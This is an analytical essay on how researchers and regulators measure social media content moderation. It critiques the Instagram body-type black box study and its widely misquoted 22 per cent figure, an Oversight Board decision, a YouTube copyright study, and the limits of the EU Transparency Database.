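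The timing of a survey can reduce self-selection. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) adds that 37 per cent did not understand why it happened. The questions differ from those on Onlinecensorship.org, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the Reddit results suggest that confusion is also common among users who don't write to campaigners.

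Ungless and colleagues instead recruited TikTok users through a paid survey service, whether or not they had a grievance. Among the 627 users whose answers they used, marginalised users often felt that TikTok had censored content that broke no rule. However, the questionnaire gave a video with very few views as an example of possible suppression, and this can also happen when a video doesn't interest people.

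Users who suspect hidden restrictions are sometimes right. In 2019 Instagram apologised to pole dancers for hiding posts under their most popular hashtags, which it called an error. It has since introduced a tool that tells users if their posts are ineligible for recommendation. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) reports a survey about this tool, answered by 100 people who post pole dancing content. According to LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026), 65 per cent said that the notices had not improved their experience, and 72 per cent said the same of the appeals. Respondents complained that the tool did not explain why Instagram had demoted a post or how to fix the problem. These creators are unusually affected, but their answers suggest that users can receive notices and still not know why their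 posts were restricted.

Onlinecensorship.org no longer appears to collect reports. Price's *Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) Launches Tracking Global Online Censorship Project* (2022) reports that EFF relaunched it in January 2022. EFF's *About Us* describes a move from collecting users' experiences to providing information, and refers people to appeal guides if they have lost posts.

EFF has since gathered reports through a separate campaign about abortion. It compared nearly 100 takedowns with the platforms' published policies and concluded that almost none of the removed posts broke them (Pinsof, 2025). In one case, Meta removed a factual post about abortion pills, citing its ban on trading prescription drugs, although it had told Amnesty International in 2024 that it allowed educational posts on the subject. Because Meta had named the rule, outsiders could compare it with the post,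 which nobody could do for the Australian page. The reports are still self-selected, and EFF, which campaigns on the issue, judged the posts itself.

An independent body that sees the posts provides a better check. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users in the European Union brought between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre overturned 52 per cent of the nearly 600 removals it reviewed, and 63 per cent of the more than 2,100 decisions to leave a post up. These percentages are not error rates for the platforms as a whole, since users choose which decisions to dispute. But they show that many complaints hold up when somebody else examines the content, and that platforms wrongly remove some posts and wrongly leave others up.

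The Centre's totals can also mislead. The Centre decided more than 10,200 disputes, but it ruled for the user by default in 7,378 of them because the platform had not supplied the content. Counting those rulings as ordinary wins would raise the overall rate at which it overturned platforms from 59 to 88 per cent.

The results were worst for account suspensions, where the Centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. It asks the platform only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, the same information the owner of the Australian page wanted, and platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it.

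## Testing from outside whether like posts are treated alike

In 2016 a plus-size blogger complained that Instagram had removed a photograph of her in a bikini and that she still didn't know why. Other women told news sites similar stories, and some accused Instagram of favouring thin women. But Instagram reportedly removed pictures of thin women too. Like the reports to Onlinecensorship.org, these stories leave out the photographs that stayed up.

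Witt, Suzor and Huggins (2019), in *The Rule of Law on Instagram*, tested formal equality, the rule-of-law value of treating like cases alike. They asked whether, among photographs of women that Instagram's rules permit, the woman's body type affects the chance that a photograph disappears. They used a black box test, which compares a system's inputs with its outputs without access to its inner workings. The inputs were photographs, and the output was whether each one was still on Instagram about a month later.

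### Collecting and sorting the photographs

Software monitored 14 hashtags. Some, such as #curvy and #stretchmarks, had featured in the controversy, while #girl was simply very popular. Every six hours the software collected the latest 20 images, and about a month later it checked whether each was still available. Of 120,866 images, 23,943 (19.8 per cent) were no longer available.

Witt and colleagues then drew a sample of 9,582 images to sort by hand. They wanted plenty of missing images to study, so they included 4,759 missing images and 4,823 surviving ones. They discarded pictures that Instagram's rules explicitly prohibited, close-ups of faces, and pictures showing women of different body types together. That left 4,944 images of women, mostly selfies and portraits.

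They sorted these by body type using a published scale of ten photographs of women with different body mass indexes, and classed 3,879 images as underweight, 524 as mid-range and 541 as overweight. The labels are rough. "Slim" might have been a better name for the underweight group, since it includes women who resemble the fifth photograph, which is average on the scale, and fewer than 20 images matched the two thinnest figures.

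A volunteer independently sorted 410 of the images. The two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.83, which is high agreement after allowing for chance. But all 410 images fell into one of the three body types, so the check doesn't seem to have covered the earlier judgement that a picture broke no rule. That judgement matters just as much, and Instagram's rules left the meaning of "nudity" fairly open.

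### Slimmer women's photographs disappeared more often

| Body type | Images coded | Missing from coded sample | Estimated rate in full collection | Odds relative to overweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 3,879 | 2,169 | 24.1% | 2.48 |
| Mid-range | 524 | 235 | 16.9% | 1.59 |
| Overweight | 541 | 183 | 11.4% | 1 |

Missing images made up half the sample, so the estimated rates give them less weight than surviving ones. Each missing image represents about five in the full collection, and each surviving image about twenty. The 183 missing overweight images therefore represent about 921, and the 358 surviving ones about 7,194, which gives an estimated missing rate of 11.4 per cent for overweight images.

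If body type had made no difference, about 283 of the 541 overweight images in the sample would have disappeared, but only 183 did. A chi-square test, which combines the gaps between actual and expected counts, gave a value of 106.016, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The association was weak, though, with a strength (phi) of 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1, so knowing a woman's body type would do little to help predict whether her photograph would disappear. The test also treats every image as independent. If one woman had posted many of the photographs and then closed her account, they would all have disappeared together, and the result would be less certain than it looks.

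The last column of the table compares odds, which are easy to confuse with chances. The odds of disappearing are the number of photographs that disappear divided by the number that stay. If 20 of 100 photographs disappear in one group and 10 of 100 in another, the chance of disappearing is twice as high in the first group, but the odds are 2.25 times as high (20/80, or 0.25, compared with 10/90, or about 0.11). In the Instagram study, the odds of disappearing were 2.48 times as high for an underweight image as for an overweight one, but the underweight image was only about 2.1 times as likely to disappear.

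Comparing odds avoids distortion from using a sample in which half the images are missing. Adding extra missing images multiplies every group's odds by the same amount, which cancels out when one group's odds are divided by another's. With about 95 per cent confidence, the true ratio is between 2.05 and 3.00 for underweight images and between 1.24 and 2.04 for mid-range ones.

### What the 22 per cent measures

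The study's best-known figure is that "up to 22 per cent" of images were potential false positives, images that disappeared although they did not appear to break Instagram's rules. In the abstract, the figure is a share of all the images, but elsewhere in the article it is a share of the images that Instagram or a user had removed.

The results table confirms the abstract's reading. In the full collection, an estimated 13,015 of the 60,381 permitted images of women were missing, which is just under 22 per cent. This figure can't be a share of the missing images, because Witt and colleagues had already discarded the pictures that broke the rules, so every missing image left in the sample was a potential false positive. Their conference abstract, *A New Black Box Methodology* (2019), reports that up to 22 per cent of the coded images were missing, but the actual share was 52 per cent because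 of how the researchers built the sample.

The 22 per cent is the rate at which permitted photographs of women disappeared for any reason. It is close to the 19.8 per cent for the whole collection, and it does not mean that Instagram wrongly removed one photograph in five.

### Who removed the photographs?

Instagram gave no public reason when an image became unavailable, so the software could not distinguish images the company had removed from those users had deleted or hidden in a private archive. Users delete photographs to tidy their profiles or because of unpleasant comments. Instagram may also have removed images for reasons unrelated to the woman's body. The article mentions copyright, and a purge of spam accounts is another possibility.

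This is a serious problem for the main finding. If Instagram removed 2 per cent of the images in every group and users deleted the other missing ones, the figures would be the same, but Instagram would have treated all three groups alike. The figures could also be the same if Instagram removed 1 per cent of the images of underweight women and 5 per cent of those of overweight women, while slimmer women deleted far more of their own pictures. In that case Instagram would be biased against larger women, as its critics alleged.

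Witt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two kinds of removal, but they still suggest that claims of favouritism towards thin women "could be overstated". Even this goes a little too far, since the figures are compatible with favouritism towards thin women, bias against them, or equal treatment.

They suggest that, if Instagram was responsible, its moderators might have followed internal rules that differed from the published ones, or applied the rules inconsistently. Pictures of thin women might have reached more people and so attracted more complaints. Instagram might also have taken special care to protect body-positive posts, after years of criticism for promoting thinness. Choosing between these explanations would take internal data or interviews with users.

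### Is consistency enough?

Some feminist scholars object to formal equality. They argue that the Anglo-American rule of law treats the white man as the model everyone else should resemble, and that a simple measure of consistency misses much of what is wrong when platforms remove women's posts. Substantive equality concerns results, and achieving it may require treating people differently, for example to make minority voices easier to hear.

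Witt and colleagues accept that these criticisms have force. They reply that formal equality is a reasonable starting point for an exploratory study and lays the groundwork for later research on substantive equality. This seems a fair defence of doing the study, but the result is still hard to interpret. If Instagram really was protecting body-positive posts, that would count as unequal treatment under the test, though a supporter of substantive equality might welcome it.

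The test also does not assess whether Instagram's rules were fair. The rules prohibited many photographs of women's nipples, and Witt and colleagues excluded prohibited pictures before making any comparisons. They also did not compare women with men. Instagram could therefore have passed the test while applying a rule that many women considered unfair.

### From mastectomy scars to the Oversight Board

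In a follow-up study, *Images of Post-Mastectomy Scarring on Instagram*, Witt and Rivera (2020) applied the same method to photographs of scars left by breast removal. These were a good choice because Instagram expressly allowed them, which left less room to argue about whether they broke the rules. Witt and Rivera classed 31 of 74 images as potential false positives. The odds of removal rose by a factor of 1.21 for each step darker in skin tone, which would compound to about 2.6 over five steps.

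None of these results was statistically significant, so the pilot does little more than justify collecting more images. Whether 31 out of 74 represents a 42 per cent removal rate depends on how the researchers drew the sample, since the earlier study had deliberately included extra missing images.

The original study later reached the Oversight Board, whose decision *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerned two Instagram posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The photographs showed one or both of them bare-chested with their nipples covered, and the captions asked for donations towards chest surgery. Meta removed both posts as sexual solicitation. After the Board took up the cases, Meta admitted it had made a mistake and restored the posts.

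The Board held that neither post broke Meta's rules, and it criticised the rules themselves. It cited Witt, Suzor and Huggins as evidence that enforcement disproportionately affects women, but it repeated the wrong version of their figure, describing up to 22 per cent of removed images as apparent false positives. It also left out the possibility that users had deleted the images. The study included no comparison with men, so it can't show that enforcement affects women more.

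The decision did not depend on the study, however. The Board also relied on other research, 130 public comments, the text of the rules, and Meta's report that it had restored the content in 21 per cent of the nudity removals that users appealed on Instagram in one quarter of 2022.

The Board discloses in its decision that one of its members co-authored one of the studies it cites. The unnamed member is presumably Suzor. Five members prepare each decision and a majority of the whole Board approves it, but the Board doesn't identify the five who prepared this one, so readers can't tell whether he was among them. The Board was right to disclose the connection, but naming the study and the member would have been more useful.

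The cases themselves show, as the black box test could not, that the platform failed to treat even the same post alike. Human moderators reviewed the first post after each of three user reports and left it up, but another moderator removed it after a fourth. Moderators cleared the second post twice before one removed it. Repeated complaints can overturn a correct decision in this way, because each new review is another chance to make a mistake.

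The Board could also see Meta's internal guidance. The public rule against implicit solicitation required an offer of, or request for, something sexual, but the guidance told moderators to count a link to a social media profile or certain outside websites as an offer or request. It also listed covered female breasts as a sexually suggestive pose. This supports one of the explanations Witt and colleagues had proposed, that moderators work from different rules than the ones users see. Meta answered all 18 of the Board's questions but could not explain why the moderators had thought these posts broke the rule.

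### YouTube gave reasons

Witt and colleagues contrasted Instagram with YouTube, which left a notice in place of a missing video. The notice showed whether the user had deleted the video, YouTube had removed it, or someone else had made a legal claim. Gray and Suzor (2020) used these notices in *Playing with machines*, a much larger study of how YouTube enforces copyright and its own rules.

An early version of the project, *Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement on YouTube* (Gray and Suzor, 2019), explains the method. Every ten seconds, software requested 50 videos that users had published about a minute earlier. Two weeks later, it checked whether each video was still available and recorded any reason YouTube gave. At that stage the sample contained 59 million videos, of which 508,406 were unavailable because of a copyright claim. About 80,000 of those were blocked only in the country of the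 researchers' server, so a test from another country would have produced a somewhat different count.

The final study covered 76.7 million videos, too many to sort by hand, so Gray and Suzor trained a language model to sort them. The early version used titles and descriptions, was trained on about 5,000 hand-labelled videos, and was more than 93 per cent accurate on test data. They used the model to pick out about 13 million videos in four categories: full films, recordings of video games, sport, and tutorials on getting round copy protection.

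Across the whole dataset, videos most often disappeared because their uploaders removed them. Closed accounts were the next most common reason, followed by blocks from Content ID, YouTube's automated system for finding copyrighted material. Formal takedown requests under American copyright law were the least common. Although this result comes from YouTube, it makes it harder to assume that Instagram removed most of the photographs missing in the earlier study.

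The reasons also showed who exercised power in each category. YouTube itself removed many of the tutorials under its terms of service. Game publishers mostly left recordings of their games alone, and the few that came down were usually removed over music claims. Sports videos were removed at high rates, by both copyright owners and YouTube. Gray and Suzor conclude that people still exercise a lot of discretion within this heavily automated system, because copyright owners decide which claims to pursue.

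But these differences don't show unequal treatment, because a pirated film and a recording of someone playing a game are not like cases, and one would expect YouTube to remove more of the films. A proper test of formal equality requires knowing both who removed each post and whether the removal was correct. The Instagram study, which compared permitted images, lacked the first piece of information, and the YouTube study lacked the second.

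The data are also from 2016 and 2017, and the method depends on YouTube choosing to publish its reasons for removals. Witt and colleagues warn that researchers tend to study the platforms whose data are easiest to obtain. An index that relies on such data gives companies an incentive not to explain their removals, because explanations give outsiders more material for criticism.

### What the European database adds

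Suzor and colleagues had called for disaggregated data, and the European Union has collected it on a huge scale since September 2023. Platforms submit the statements of reasons they write under the Digital Services Act to a public Transparency Database. Each moderation action has its own record, and the data are available daily, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

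If a researcher tried to repeat the Instagram study with this database, users' deletions would no longer confuse the results, because the database covers the platform's own actions.

The researcher still couldn't sort the photographs by body type. *Record Sufficiency* notes that platforms submit their records without personal data, and a photograph of a recognisable woman is personal data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the picture broke the rule either.

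The database also lacks the photographs that Instagram left up. If it listed 10,000 removals for nudity, the records would not show how many similar photographs had stayed up. Witt and colleagues could calculate removal rates only because they collected images before knowing which would disappear. Anyone repeating their study would still have to collect images in advance, and would then need a way to match each missing image to its record.

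The stated grounds can also be vague. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to map the database's categories to platforms' own terms and conditions. This could help researchers work out which rule a platform probably relied on, but it can't show that the platform applied the rule correctly.

There is also reason to doubt the counts. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared Instagram's database records with the transparency reports that it publishes under the same law. The numbers of closed accounts did not match:

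| Instagram's transparency report | Closures in the report | Closures in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

The database had too few closures in two periods and too many in the next, so researchers can't correct for a steady undercount. Sekwenz and colleagues treat such mismatches as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. The mismatches may instead arise because the two sources count different things, since Instagram's reports refer to account "terminations" and its database entries to "restrictions". Instagram also acknowledged in its risk assessment that it generated some records afterwards from its logs. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, found that Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling the two sets of figures.

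The reports also have problems. In the first one, Instagram gave a total of 76.3 million content removals, but the categories it listed added up to only 4.9 million, and the rest fell under "other violations". Much of this may have been spam, which first got its own category in the second report, with 29.6 million removals. By the fourth report, the unexplained remainder had shrunk to about 148,000, which is an improvement. Over the same four reports, total removals fell to 6.8 million, and Instagram did not explain why. If an index tracked total removals from year to year, its readers could easily mistake a change in accounting for a change in moderation.

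Comparing platforms is no easier. *Record Sufficiency* reports that studies have found large differences in what platforms submit to the database. In the transparency reports, Instagram measures its automated moderation by the share of decisions it reverses, which was 8.4 per cent, while TikTok reports an error rate of 1.4 per cent. These figures do not show that TikTok's system is six times more accurate, because the companies define mistakes differently.

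Some of what platforms do to posts may not be visible from outside. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Meta described demoting "borderline" posts in users' feeds even when the posts broke no rule, but the researchers could not trace these demotions in the database or Instagram's reports. A black box test that only checks whether a photograph is still available would also miss them.
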